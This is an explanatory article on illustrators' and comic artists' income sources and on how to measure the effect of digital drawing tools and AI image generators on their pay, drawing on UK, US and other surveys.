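# How digital drawing and image generators have affected illustrators' and comic artists' incomes

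## How do illustrators and comic artists earn money, and how can a tool's effect on it be measured?

Illustrators make pictures for other people to use in book covers, magazine articles, packaging, advertisements and greeting cards. Comic artists tell stories in drawn panels, either alone or in a team that splits up the pencilling, inking, colouring and lettering. From the 1990s onwards, many illustrators and comic artists took up digital drawing, which means drawing by hand on a tablet or screen with software such as Photoshop, Procreate or Clip Studio Paint. In 2022, image generators such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the NovelAI generator reached the public. These programs produce a finished picture from a typed description or an example image, so a client who uses one may not need an artist, whereas digital drawing still requires an artist to draw the picture.

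It is hard to tell whether digital drawing or image generators have made artists poorer, because most artists earn money in several ways, few of which appear in official records. People who argue about the question also use different measures, such as fees, job adverts or the number of pictures on a website.

### Where the money comes from

Most illustration work starts with a commission, a picture that an artist makes to order for an agreed fee. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) reports a survey of 380 illustrators by the design magazine Creative Boom. Of the 323 who answered the question about how they charge, 163 set a fee for the whole project, 90 mix methods, 40 charge by the day and 30 price mainly by licensing. People in the trade like to compare day rates (the median was £350 among 88 UK illustrators), but few of the respondents charge that way. Day rates are also weak evidence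 about income, because nobody knows how many days each artist sold.

An illustrator's project fee usually covers a licence to use the picture. As the British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* explains, illustrators generally keep the copyright and let the client reproduce the picture in a defined way, for a defined period and in a defined territory. The client pays a licence fee for that permission, and the fee depends on the use as well as the labour. Design Week's *Tips on getting paid fairly as a freelance illustrator*, which passes on advice from the Association of Illustrators, the British trade body, recommends charging more for a more visible use, a larger territory, a longer term or a bigger client. The London Freelance Branch's *Illustrations and cartoons*, a list of suggested minimum fees from the National Union of Journalists, gives £600 for a book jacket with UK rights only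 and £920 for the same jacket with world rights in all languages.

Fees vary much more between kinds of use. The Brighton Illustrators Group's *Derek Brazell’s Advice on Fees* gives 2016 figures of £230 to £250 for a small picture in a mid-sized consumer magazine, £800 to £1,000 for an adult fiction cover, and £6,500 to £7,000 for a year of UK advertising for a large snack company. Because the snack advertisement pays nearly thirty times as much as the magazine picture, losing that one job in a year would noticeably reduce an illustrator's income but barely change their number of commissions.

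Online stock libraries license the same ready-made picture to many buyers, and the artist gets a small payment each time. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide from the American designers' association, presents stock as an option for designers who cannot commission a unique illustration, and advises that clients are safer licensing directly from the illustrator. Stock buyers already accept pictures that were not made specifically for them, so they are plausible early customers for image generators.

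Comic artists often earn a page rate, a fee for each finished page. The Cartoonist Cooperative's *2023 Comics Worker Survey* (2024) collected answers from about 100 people in the US comics trade and found average rates of $95 a page for pencils, $70 for inks and $60 for colours. The Cooperative asked for the highest rate each person received in 2022, so typical rates are probably lower. Someone who pencils, inks and colours a 24-page issue at those averages grosses $5,400.

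Longer books usually come with an advance, which a publisher pays before publication and then recovers from the artist's royalties. A royalty is a share of each copy's price or of the publisher's profit. Penguin's *Book advances and royalties* explains that publishers size the advance by the sales they expect and pay it in instalments. For comics of 150 to 300 pages, the Cartoonist Cooperative found an average advance of $30,000, or between $100 and $200 a page. It is typically paid in four parts, on signing, after the pencils, after the inks, and on completion or publication. The artist might receive $15,000 in the first year and wait another year or two for the rest. Because of this delay, if a new tool leads publishers to sign fewer comics this year, artists' annual incomes may not show the effect until well after.

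Contracts vary around this pattern. The Australian Society of Authors describes deals that combine page rates with royalties on copies sold above a threshold. Under "work for hire", the usual arrangement for characters such as Spider-Man, the company owns the art, and the Cooperative found that most of its respondents earn nothing further from royalties or merchandise. In Creative Bloq's *7 must-know tips for illustrators negotiating a book contract*, the Association of Illustrators' membership manager suggests a "kill fee" for cancelled work of 25% of the total before the artist delivers rough sketches, 50% after the roughs and 100% after the final artwork.

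Many people in comics earn money without a publisher. The Beat's *Report comics creators struggling despite a thriving industry* (2026) summarises a survey of 689 people in British comics. Of these, 57% earned something from self-published print, 39% from traditional publishing, 30% from private commissions and 25% from merchandise. Most (72%) also had work outside comics. More of them than in 2020 used Patreon, Ko-fi or Substack, websites through which readers pay artists directly, often by monthly subscription.

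Painters and some illustrators sell originals. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists*, most fine art is sold by the artist or through private galleries and dealers, with the artist and the gallery or dealer agreeing in advance how to divide the proceeds. The buyer of an original does not get the right to reproduce it, so the artist can sell a painting and still license the picture. Creative United's *Understanding UK artists livelihoods* found that 56% of the artists who responded earned less than £5,000 from selling their art in 2024.

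Finally there are wages. Games companies, animation studios and some publishers employ artists on a salary, with the employer usually owning what they draw.

### Freelance income and official records

Of these sources of income, only wages reliably pass through an employer's payroll, which is where governments look for pay data. The UK's Office for National Statistics (2025) bases its annual earnings survey on a 1% sample of employees, identified through the tax records that employers file. SPICe Spotlight's *Earnings in Scotland* (2025), from the Scottish Parliament's research service, notes that the survey therefore excludes self-employed earnings. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which draws on a sample of 1.1 million workplaces, also leaves out the self-employed.

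Most artists work for themselves. In the United States, 58% of craft and fine artists, a category that includes illustrators, were self-employed in 2025. Creative Australia puts the figure for Australian artists at 78% in their creative work. The US government's median wage of $55,290 for craft and fine artists covers only the minority who are employees.

Data on freelancers' incomes comes mainly from tax returns and from surveys by unions, trade bodies and universities. For its *New Report* (2024), CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveyed 1,451 UK visual artists and found a median self-employed income of £12,500 among those whose main occupation was art. CREATe reached them through trade associations, unions and the societies that collect copyright fees, and it warns that this method cannot establish how many artists there are. Voluntary surveys also attract people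 with a grievance or an interest in the subject. Trade surveys therefore cover more of the relevant people than official statistics do, but their samples are less reliable.

### The arithmetic of an income

For one artist over one year, before costs and tax, the sum is simple:

income = (number of jobs × average fee) + royalties

"Royalties" here means all income that arrives without a new job, including subscriptions and stock payments. An illustrator with no royalties who completes 20 commissions at £500 each earns £10,000. If clients order 17 the next year and the average fee falls to £450, the illustrator earns £7,650, which is 23.5% less.

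The number of jobs fell 15% and the fee fell 10%, so the illustrator's commission income fell to 76.5% of its earlier level (85% of 90%), a loss of 23.5%. A researcher who counted only commissions would report a loss of 15%, and one who looked only at fees would report 10%, so both would understate the loss. If the illustrator had also earned a steady £2,000 in royalties, her total income would have fallen 19.6%, from £12,000 to £9,650. The same shock therefore takes a smaller share of income from an artist whose back catalogue earns royalties.

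Inflation also affects how much an income is worth. Real income is income adjusted for inflation. If an illustrator charges £500 throughout a period in which prices rise 25%, the fee at the end buys what £400 bought at the start (500 divided by 1.25). It has lost a fifth of its value, and she would have to charge £625 to keep up with inflation. After the same rise in prices, the £7,650 above is worth £6,120 at the starting prices, nearly 39% less than £10,000.

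The Beat's *The one about comic book page rates again* calculates that a rate of $150 for a page of pencils in 2005 would have to be $240.93 in 2024 to keep its value. Some artists still get $150, so their rate has lost about 38% of its buying power, most of it before image generators were widely known. Researchers comparing artists' pay over a decade have to adjust for inflation before they can attribute a loss to a tool.

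### How a tool can change an artist's income

Software companies advertise that their tools make drawing faster. If new software halves the 20 hours the illustrator spends on each £500 picture, and clients still order 20 pictures at that price, she earns the same as before and saves 200 hours. The spare time may be very welcome, but her income rises only if clients order more pictures or she uses the time for other paid work.

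Her competitors can buy the same software. If one of them starts charging £300 a picture and that becomes the going rate, she needs 34 commissions to pass £10,000 again, 70% more than before. Whether those extra commissions exist depends on how much more clients buy when prices fall, which economists call the elasticity of demand. A monthly magazine has twelve covers a year and won't buy more because they got cheaper, but someone who wouldn't pay £500 for a portrait of their dog might well pay £300. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes the same effect across whole industries: higher productivity lowers prices, which can raise employment when consumers respond by buying much more. For the illustrator to work her old 400 hours, clients would have to order 40 pictures, twice as many as before.

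Substitution happens when a client or viewer chooses a tool's output instead of an artist's work, and the job disappears. The review separates tools that make people better at tasks they keep from tools that move the task to a machine. Digital drawing is mostly the first kind. An image generator can be either, depending on who uses it. An artist might generate a rough background and paint over it, while a client might generate the whole cover.

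The mere possibility of substitution can also push down fees. A client who could get something passable for almost nothing can bargain harder, and the artist may accept £400 for a £500 job. A count of commissions would not show this loss, because the artist still got the job.

When a tool makes pictures easier to produce, people who could not previously sell one enter the market. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that the effect on pay depends on which part of the work the tool takes over. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the job and the premium for expertise shrinks. If it takes over the inexpert part, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify, and pay can rise. For illustration, the effect depends on what clients were paying for. Some wanted a competent picture of a castle, while others wanted an artist who could read a manuscript, find the image in it and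 redraw it four times without losing the idea. I expect the tool to affect these two markets quite differently.

More entrants and more pictures can lead to market saturation, where supply grows faster than demand and each picture sells less or gets less attention. For example, if a stock library has 10,000 pictures and 1,000 sales a month, an artist with 200 pictures there can expect 20 sales. If the library doubles to 20,000 pictures and sales rise to 1,200, she can expect only 12, a fall of 40%. This can happen even if no buyer prefers generated pictures to hers, because the sales are spread over more pictures.

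Crowding out means that human artists produce less, or quit, because generated pictures compete with theirs. Some take a teaching post, some stop uploading, and some never start. Substitution and crowding out often occur together, but either can happen alone. An artist can lose clients and keep drawing at a loss, and another can quit out of discouragement before losing any.

A tool can also create new demand. A novelist who had never considered hiring a cover artist may generate a few covers, discover what she wants, and then hire one. Companies may pay artists to repair or finish generated pictures. The review notes that entirely new tasks can offset the loss of old ones. Counting jobs does not show whether the new work pays as well as the old.

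### Median and mean

Artists' incomes are very unequal, so the choice of average makes a big difference. The mean is the total income divided by the number of people. The median is the income of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by income. If five illustrators earn £4,000, £8,000, £10,000, £14,000 and £64,000, their mean income is £20,000, more than four of them earn, and their median is £10,000.

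The Office for National Statistics prefers the median because a few very high earners can raise the mean. Something similar happened in the Cartoonist Cooperative's survey, where the mean income from comics was $21,000 and the median $10,000. The mean can also change when most people's incomes have not. If the richest of the five illustrators earns another £10,000, the mean rises to £22,000 even though the other four earn the same as before.

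The median can also mislead when a tool may be driving people out of the profession. Suppose the two poorest of five illustrators give up. The remaining three still earn £10,000, £14,000 and £64,000, but the median rises from £10,000 to £14,000 and the mean from £20,000 to over £29,000. A survey that reached only those three would show a large rise in income, although none of them earns more than before.

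Changes in who answers a survey can have the same effect. downthetubes (2026), a British comics news site, reports that 95 of the 689 respondents to the UK comics survey were amateurs with no intention of earning money from comics, while 162 had established careers. If that mixture shifts slightly between surveys, the median income can change even if nobody's earnings do.

### Difference-in-differences

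A fall in illustrators' real incomes since 2022 would not prove that image generators caused it, because publishers might have cut budgets or a recession might have hit all freelancers. To measure the effect of image generators, a researcher would need to know what illustrators would have earned if nobody had released one, and those earnings can't be observed.

Difference-in-differences is one way to estimate a tool's effect on income. The researcher finds a group that the tool affects much less, and uses the change in that group's income to stand in for what would have happened to illustrators without the tool. In an invented example, illustrators on a freelance website earn an average of £1,000 a month before an image generator comes out and £800 a month one year later. Over the same period, the average for piano teachers who find pupils through the same website falls from £900 to £850.

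| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | £1,000 | £800 | −£200 |
| Piano teachers | £900 | £850 | −£50 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −£150 |

The illustrators lost £200, but the teachers, who were not affected by the image generator, lost £50, so the method attributes only the other £150 to the tool. The two groups can start from different incomes, but the method assumes that without the tool the illustrators' income would have changed by the same amount as the teachers', a fall of £50. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

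Comparing illustrators' incomes with teachers' to measure a tool's effect assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can check this directly, because the tool did arrive, but researchers can check whether the two groups' incomes moved together in the years before. Suppose illustrators' incomes fell by £150 more than teachers' in the year after the tool arrived, but had already been falling by £100 a year more before then. If that earlier trend would have continued anyway, the tool accounts for £50 of the £150.

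Even with a good history, the estimate can be wrong if the tool also affects the comparison group. If some illustrators give up and start teaching piano on the same website, they push down the teachers' income, which narrows the gap between the two groups and makes the estimate too small. If AI reduced income across all freelance work by the same proportion, the estimated effect would be zero. The method measures how much more the tool affected one group than another, so its accuracy depends on the choice of comparison group. Some national studies choose theirs with an exposure index, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with.

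### Income, jobs, pictures and attention

Most studies of artists and image generators measure one of four things, and readers tend to take any of the four as evidence that artists are either losing money or doing fine.

Income, meaning what artists earn in a year, is the hardest to observe. Jobs are easier, since a freelance website can count adverts or completed contracts and a government can count employees. But a job count can leave out a lot, as with the 17 commissions at £450, and income can fall while the number of jobs rises if fees are low enough.

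The number of pictures posted online is easy to count but is a poor measure of artists' income. Uploads to an image-sharing site may double because thousands of people are using a generator for fun, with no intention of selling anything. The number online may also fall because artists take down their portfolios to keep them away from AI companies, while their commissions continue as before.

Sales figures are a weak guide to artists' pay. The UK comics market grew 13.9% in 2025 to a record £78.7 million, yet 89% of the survey respondents with income from traditional publishing made less than the full-time living wage of £22,308 from it. Views, likes and followers are an even weaker guide. The Beat notes that Instagram does not itself pay for views, so a cartoonist with half a million followers there may earn nothing directly from them. A following can still bring in other work. The visibility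 of one cartoonist's strip, *Beetle Moses*, led to illustration jobs for American football teams. An artist whose audience moves to generated pictures this year might lose a commission like that next year, or might lose nothing, and a count of likes would not show which.

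## What happened to illustrators' incomes during the shift to digital drawing?

The median UK visual artist's income from self-employment fell 47.5% after inflation between 2010 and 2023, according to CREATe. Image generators had been publicly available for only a year or so by the end of that period, so they are unlikely to explain most of the fall. From about 1990, illustrators moved from paint to screens, clients began to find artists online, and anyone with a tablet could try to sell a picture. Incomes fell over much of this period, and people in the trade often blame digital drawing. The evidence that digital drawing caused the fall is weak, and some evidence contradicts it.

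### From paint to tablets

For most of the 1990s, illustrators still worked mainly in oil, acrylic, watercolour or pen and ink, according to the Norman Rockwell Museum's *The Decade 1990-2000*. Learning to draw on a computer took hundreds of hours and meant buying the machine, so image software at first increased the time and money needed to enter the trade. The illustrator Bob Staake bought his first Macintosh in 1994 and used Photoshop to colour his scanned pen drawings. In a comment on The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*, he recalls defending this for years to other illustrators, who thought he pressed a button and got a finished picture.

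The software mostly saved time on changes. If a client wants a red coat to be green, an illustrator working in gouache has to repaint it, while one using Photoshop can recolour it in seconds. Digital drawing became cheaper to take up later, as the prices of computers and drawing tablets fell. Procreate, an iPad drawing app released in 2011, costs about as much as a few tubes of good paint, and a beginner who already has an iPad can practise on it for years without buying materials.

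Email also changed the business for illustrators who never drew on a screen. The museum notes that many learned just enough to scan their paintings and send the files to clients. An illustrator in Leeds could deliver to a New York magazine as quickly as one in Brooklyn, so both had more potential clients and more competitors.

Finding clients also got cheaper. American illustrators used to buy advertising pages in annual directories such as *American Showcase*. One illustrator recalls on The Daily Cartoonist that he told the caricaturist Mort Drucker to buy a double page and wait for the phone to ring. Illustrators could later advertise on their own websites for much less. Freelance sites such as Elance, which opened in 1999, and Fiverr, which opened in 2010, let clients compare prices from artists in dozens of countries.

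| Change | Time | Cost of entry | Pool of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image software | Less, after long practice | Higher at first | Little change at first |
| Tablets and cheap drawing apps | Less | Much lower | Wider |
| Emailed artwork | Less for delivery | Little change | Wider |
| Online portfolios | Little change | Lower | Wider |
| Global freelance sites | Less for finding small jobs | Lower | Much wider |
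| Low-priced stock libraries | None for pictures already drawn | Lower | Wider, and old pictures compete too |

The internet also brought new work, because companies needed pictures for their websites. The museum describes this as a new market for freelancers and a source of some full-time jobs. Nobody measured well whether this demand grew as fast as the number of competitors.

### Cheap stock pictures

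Stock pictures are older than digital drawing. The graphic design magazine Eye (1994) traces picture agencies to the growth of magazines in the 1920s, and a formal market in stock photographs to the 1970s. In the 1990s stock became much cheaper and easier to buy. Companies sold collections on CD-ROM under "royalty-free" licences, which let buyers reuse a picture after paying once.

By February 2001, eight in ten creative professionals were downloading single royalty-free images and 85% were using CD collections, according to figures from the research firm TrendWatch in WhatTheyThink's *Royalty free image use increasing with creatives* (2001). But CreativePro's *The Art of Business* reports that 27% of creative professionals said they had never used royalty-free images and never would. Much of this stock was photography, so the figures are better evidence of designers' buying habits than of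 how many sales illustrators lost.

The Norman Rockwell Museum attributes those habits mainly to graphic designers' use of desktop computers, rather than to how illustrators drew. Designers took on production work that they used to send out, such as typesetting, scanning and retouching. This left them less time to brief illustrators, so many bought ready-made pictures instead of commissioning new ones.

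Illustrators could also sell rights to their existing pictures through stock agencies, which promised that many small sales would make up for the missing commission fee. Gibbs, in *Penny for Your Thoughts*, didn't believe this and refused their offers, comparing the business to a supermarket chain's motto, "Pile it high, sell it cheap." Richmond, in *Sign of the Illustration Apocalypse?*, complained that Seymour Chwast, one of the best-known American illustrators, was selling 500 of his images royalty-free, but admitted that he might accept six figures himself for the old drawings in his basement. A sale like Chwast's makes sense for an artist with many unused drawings, but other illustrators then have to compete with 500 more good, cheap pictures.

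Stock art also sells well in bad years. Heidi Tolliver-Nigro, the analyst CreativePro quotes, explains that in a good economy clients run more projects and need more pictures, while in a bad one they cut their budgets for commissioned art and buy stock instead. Some clients therefore learned during recessions to manage without illustrators. In 2020 the designer Neil Littman, describing his own buying in a comment on Design Week's *Illustrators’ Survey 2019/2020 reveals continued financial struggle of profession*, guessed that about half the market had gone to stock, though not conceptual editorial work, where the picture has to fit a particular article.

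### What artists earned

The longest UK comparison comes from two surveys, in 2010 and 2024. The Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects copyright payments for visual artists, commissioned both, and the legal scholar Martin Kretschmer worked on both. *Copyright contracts and earnings of visual creators* (Kretschmer, Singh and colleagues, 2011) reports the first survey, which was emailed to about 5,800 artists, most of them from the DACS payment database. About 11% replied, including 96 illustrators. The 66 illustrators who gave their income had a median of £15,723 for 2009/10, when the UK median wage was £21,320. The 58 who spent at least half their working time on art had a median of £19,000.

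Illustrators in the 2024 survey had a median income of £12,500, according to The Art Newspaper's *UK artists earning as little as £7500 per year says new report* (2024). It is unclear which of the two 2010 figures to compare with this, so the table uses both. CREATe sorted its respondents by the occupation that took most of their time, which suggests using the £19,000 figure, but that figure comes from a slightly smaller group.

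| | 2010, all who gave income | 2010, at least half their time on art | 2024 survey | Fall before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | £15,723 | £19,000 | £12,500 | 20% to 34% |
| Photographers | £15,000 | £19,000 | £12,500 | 17% to 34% |
| Fine artists (painters in 2024) | £10,000 | £12,000 | £7,500 | 25% to 38% |

Illustrators lost between 47% and 56% of their buying power, based on the inflation adjustment that CREATe's figures imply. These estimates are rough because the 2010 median comes from 58 illustrators, and a few more well-paid replies could have moved it by thousands of pounds.

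Press coverage often gives a smaller loss for visual artists as a whole than CREATe's 47.5%. The University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* describes the change from £16,000 to £12,500 as a 40% decrease. That is a 22% fall in cash, and a 40% real fall would require prices to have risen about 30%. UK consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2010 and 2023, so CREATe's figure is better.

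A more serious weakness is that the comparison has only two dates, and the later one falls after the release of image generators, so it cannot show how far incomes had already dropped by 2021. The Illustrators' Survey of 2019/20, run by the illustrator Ben O'Brien, provides some earlier evidence. Design Week reports that 60% of the full-time illustrators who answered earned no more than £20,000 a year, so their median must have been £20,000 or less. The £19,000 of 2010 was worth about £22,900 in 2019 prices. On that comparison, the typical illustrator's real income had fallen at least 13% before Midjourney was released. The samples differ, but the true fall may be larger, because the 2010 group included people who spent only half their working time on art. O'Brien also found that over half of illustrators worked mainly on commissions under £500.

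The results of another survey, by the illustrator directory Hireillo, seem to conflict with this. Hireillo surveyed 1,500 people worldwide, with data from 2018 to 2024. The Daily Cartoonist reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and falling for part-timers. Prices in both countries rose by about a quarter over those years, so a full-timer's pay could rise in pounds or dollars and still buy less. The full-time median would also rise if low earners stopped working full-time.

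### What fee guides can and can't add

American evidence on illustrators' pay is mostly about fees, since the main US wage survey leaves out the self-employed. The Graphic Artists Guild, a US trade body, publishes a handbook of price ranges that illustrators often consult. Richmond, in *Sunday Mailbag*, recommends it for its model contracts but tells readers to more or less ignore the prices. In 2012, most of the fees he could get were only just reaching the low end of the ranges in his edition, from about 2001. He is an established magazine caricaturist, so beginners were presumably doing worse. A rise in the handbook's ranges between editions is therefore poor evidence that illustrators' pay has risen.

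Union fee lists also record what unions think members should ask for, and many clients pay less. The National Union of Journalists suggested a minimum of £330 for a UK-only book jacket in 2008, on London Freelance, and now suggests £600. That is a rise of 82%, over a period in which the surveys show illustrators' median income falling.

In January 2019, *The Million Dollar Question (Sort Of)* (Field, 2019) reported that the Association of Illustrators had taken legal advice and would stop running its annual pricing survey. The survey had been the UK's best record of actual fees, so when image generators arrived three years later, there was no up-to-date series from the trade body to compare new fees against.

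### Did digital drawing lower incomes?

Some illustrators are sure that digital tools reduced their incomes. One commenter at The Daily Cartoonist writes that AI did not kill illustration, since "Mr. Adobe" had already done so in the 1990s. By 1995, he says, advertising agencies no longer called professional illustrators, because the agencies' own salaried art directors could make pictures on a computer even if they couldn't draw. Another commenter says he taught comic publishers to colour pages in Photoshop and expected them to hire him, but they hired beginners who were excited to be in comics and would work for a third of the price.

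In this way, software can let people who charge less enter a trade. But the second commenter then returned to textbook illustration, where his speed and print-ready digital files helped him win work. The same program had both hurt and helped him, and we can't tell from an anecdote which effect was larger across the trade.

According to the Norman Rockwell Museum, illustrators earned 1980s rates throughout the 1990s, when most of them still painted by hand. A recession early in the decade had made clients cautious. By the end of the decade, even illustrators who used to earn very good livings needed other sources of income. Digital drawing was too rare in the early 1990s to have held down everyone's fees.

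Magazine fees had probably been losing value since long before the shift to digital drawing. Today's Inspiration (2008), a blog about the history of illustration, estimated that a 1950s fee for a double-page magazine picture was worth $10,000 to $20,000 in 2008 money. Its writer, an illustrator in the smaller Canadian market, had never received more than $1,500 for magazine work. This comparison exaggerates the fall because it sets the top of one market against an ordinary career in another, but a gap that large would be hard to attribute to Photoshop.

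The fall in fine artists' incomes is also evidence against the theory that digital drawing cut illustrators' incomes. If it had, illustrators should have lost more than fine artists, who mostly sell physical objects and are little affected by drawing apps. But in the two DACS surveys, fine artists' median income fell by at least as much as illustrators', whichever 2010 figure one uses. Kretschmer said in 2024 that the fall seemed to run "across the board, from illustrators to photographers and fine artists."

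This comparison is a crude difference-in-differences. Many illustrators had already gone digital by 2010, so it misses the years when the tools first spread. Painters may also be a poor comparison group. Brexit, for instance, could have hurt painters who ship canvases abroad more than illustrators who email files. The result weakens the claim that cheap apps and tablets lowered illustrators' pay in the 2010s, but it is little evidence about the 1990s.

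The only evidence for the decade before 2010 is what artists remembered. Kretschmer and colleagues asked them whether their bargaining position had changed over the previous ten years, and 51% of illustrators said it had improved, while 23% said it had weakened. The researchers warn that people usually gain bargaining power as they get older and better known, and that artists who had given up were unlikely to answer. Age would be expected to help photographers too, but 49% of them said their position had weakened and only 22% said it had improved.

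Photographers in the study blamed picture libraries, shrinking press budgets and amateurs with cameras. The competition from amateurs may explain why illustrators fared better. A passer-by in the right place could take a picture with a digital camera or phone that a newspaper would print. Owning a drawing tablet doesn't make someone able to draw, so far fewer amateurs could offer clients usable illustrations.

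No study isolates the effect of digital drawing tools on illustrators' incomes. Such a study would have had to follow illustrators who switched in the 1990s and similar ones who didn't, recording what both groups earned before and after. Early adopters also weren't typical. Staake already had a successful career when he bought his Macintosh, so his later income is weak evidence of the computer's effect. Even a good comparison might miss some of the effect, because any fall in the going rate caused by digital tools would also have hurt illustrators who stuck with paint.

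### Magazines, contracts and more artists

Some other explanations have better evidence, including that magazines gave illustrators less space. In the illustration magazine Varoom, the design writer Steven Heller recalled that illustration held prime editorial space from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s and into the 1990s. Later, most of the work on offer was "spots", small pictures that fill a corner of a page, and even accomplished illustrators had to take them. Charles Hively, who published a magazine about illustration, told Heller that illustrators his age knew how far fees had dropped and how many assignments had disappeared.

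Magazine fees also failed to keep up with prices. Today's Inspiration (2011) reported one illustrator's impression that editorial fees had been largely flat for twenty years, while American prices rose about 65% between 1991 and 2011. An illustrator whose fee never changed would have had to draw 65% more pictures to earn the same income after inflation, and faster software may have helped some illustrators do so.

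Contracts also got worse, though the effect on income is less clear. An illustrator who assigns copyright gives it up entirely, so the client can reuse the picture without paying again. In the 2010 survey, 72% of illustrators had clients who tried to get the copyright, and 37% said that assignments had become more common over ten years, against 5% who said less common. But four in five had tried to negotiate a contract in the previous year, and four in five had assigned copyright in a quarter of their contracts or fewer. More illustrators said that their income from reuse had gone up (27%) than down (14%). By 2010, pressure from clients was widespread but had not yet removed most illustrators' licence income.

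In McGowan-Lowe's *Industry survey* of 1,698 UK photographers, those who kept their copyright made an average profit of £19,272, 33% more than the £14,471 made by those who gave it away by default. The difference suggests what copyright may be worth, but some of it surely arises because photographers with plenty of clients can turn down bad contracts and would have earned more anyway.

Growth in the number of illustrators is the explanation most closely tied to cheap tools, and it is the hardest to check. Today's Inspiration described an impression that there were far more illustrators than assignments, but CREATe's surveys can't be used to count illustrators. CREATe's 2024 report argues that social media diluted the value of professional work by letting anyone post pictures. Social media also brought some artists money. The Art Newspaper reports that artists who used it got almost 20% of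 their income from sources such as brand partnerships and fan donations, and one artist credited a large Instagram following for a £75,000 job that took three months.

For the years just before image generators, CREATe's lead researchers, Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, emphasized the pandemic and Brexit. Of the artists they surveyed, 56.5% had noticed a change in UK or EU demand for their work since Brexit, and nearly all of those said it was for the worse.

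### The decline that image generators joined

A real fall of 47.5% over thirteen years averages nearly 5% a year. If a survey found that illustrators' real incomes dropped 15% between 2021 and 2023, a continuation of the earlier decline would account for almost 10 of those 15 points. Attributing the whole loss to image generators would then overstate their effect nearly threefold.

The decline was probably uneven. The pandemic hit in 2020, and UK prices rose about 17% between 2021 and 2023, which would cut the buying power of an unchanged income by nearly 15%. Losses from inflation were therefore concentrated in the same months that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public, so the effects of inflation and image generators are easy to confuse.

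Illustrators answering surveys also have difficulty separating AI's effect on their pay from other causes. In Creative Boom's 2026 pricing survey, 16% of those who said AI had significantly affected their work felt fairly paid, compared with 38% of those who said it hadn't affected them. Cowan doubts that any survey could show whether AI is pulling rates down or is being blamed for a slow year.

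## How many illustrators report losing work or income to image generators?

In a 2026 Association of Illustrators survey of 549 UK illustrators, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI instead, up from 32% a year earlier. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*.

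More than half of the 549 respondents had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months, and 22% said their illustration income had fallen by more than half. The Chinese wording could also mean that 22% of those whose income fell lost more than half of it, which would be about one in eight of all respondents.

Among surveyed illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on it, more than half had lost £2,500 or more in the past year, 40% had lost at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. The median loss was between £2,500 and £5,000, or 20% to 40% of the £12,500 median income that CREATe found for the trade. About 250 of the 549 respondents had lost work, so even if all of them gave a figure, at most about 60, or 11% of the sample, reported losing £10,000 or more.

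Clients also changed the jobs they still gave to illustrators. Of the respondents, 31% had come under pressure to accept lower fees and 27% had clients who wanted the work sooner. Most (62%) had found generated images in a brief (the client's description of the job) or on a mood board (reference pictures that show the look the client wants). And 36% said clients had asked them to copy, alter or redraw a generated picture.

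Redrawing is paid work, but it may pay less than an original commission would have, so the 36% figure doesn't show whether those illustrators gained or lost money.

Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. Illustrators in the first group may work for smaller clients or be earlier in their careers, but that is a guess. The overall figure of 46% implies that about 42% of the sample described themselves as marginalised. If only 20% had, with the same rates of lost work in each group, the overall figure would have been 41%. A change in who answered could therefore account for some of the rise since 2025.

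The association warns in its report against blaming AI for all of this. Illustrators also face a weak economy and creative budgets that have been under pressure for years.

### Other surveys

A 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, translators and illustrators, found a lower figure. According to WritersServices, a quarter of the illustrators who responded had lost work to generative AI. That is hard to compare with the third reported in 2025 and the nearly half in 2026, because the 2024 respondents were members of a different organisation. The 787 respondents also included writers and translators, so the quarter comes from a much smaller number of illustrators.

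Campaigners have repeated the 2025 figure widely. Doran, in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, writes that 32% of illustrators had lost work, with an average loss of £9,262 each. The chief executive of the Society of Authors gave the same average to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, but put the share at "over a third" (*AI and copyright*, 2025, transcript). The Independent reported that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled. The identical sum suggests that the first two were quoting the same survey. The Independent probably was too, so the three reports are probably one piece of evidence.

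Outside the UK, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly 60% lived in the United States, and the group included graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists as well as illustrators. Of those who answered, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, 43% were neutral, and 61% reported some disruption to their employment or business. But 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Many of these artists evidently think the market is shrinking but haven't lost money so far, or can't tell whether they have.

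The lowest figure comes from Japan, where a survey by the Freelance League of Japan found that about 12% of creatives, including manga artists and illustrators, had lost income because of generative AI (*One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 2026). Many said clients wanted shorter deadlines and lower fees, often assuming the artist would use AI. In France, a survey on the subject opened only in November 2026.

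Creative Boom asked a broader question in its survey of 380 illustrators, which Cowan reported. Scott's *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common* reports that about 60% said AI had affected their work or income, and a third of those, or about one in five of all respondents, said the effect was significant. "Affected" can include good effects, such as faster research or a new client, but Cowan found that the significantly affected were less likely to feel fairly paid, which suggests that most of the effects were bad.

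| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 380 illustrators, 2026 | AI had affected their work or income | about 60% |
| The same 380 | AI had affected it significantly | about 20% |
| 378 visual artists, mostly in the US, 2025–26 | AI had reduced their income | 54% |
| 549 UK illustrators, 2026 | They had lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| UK illustrators, 2025 | They had lost work because of AI | 32% |
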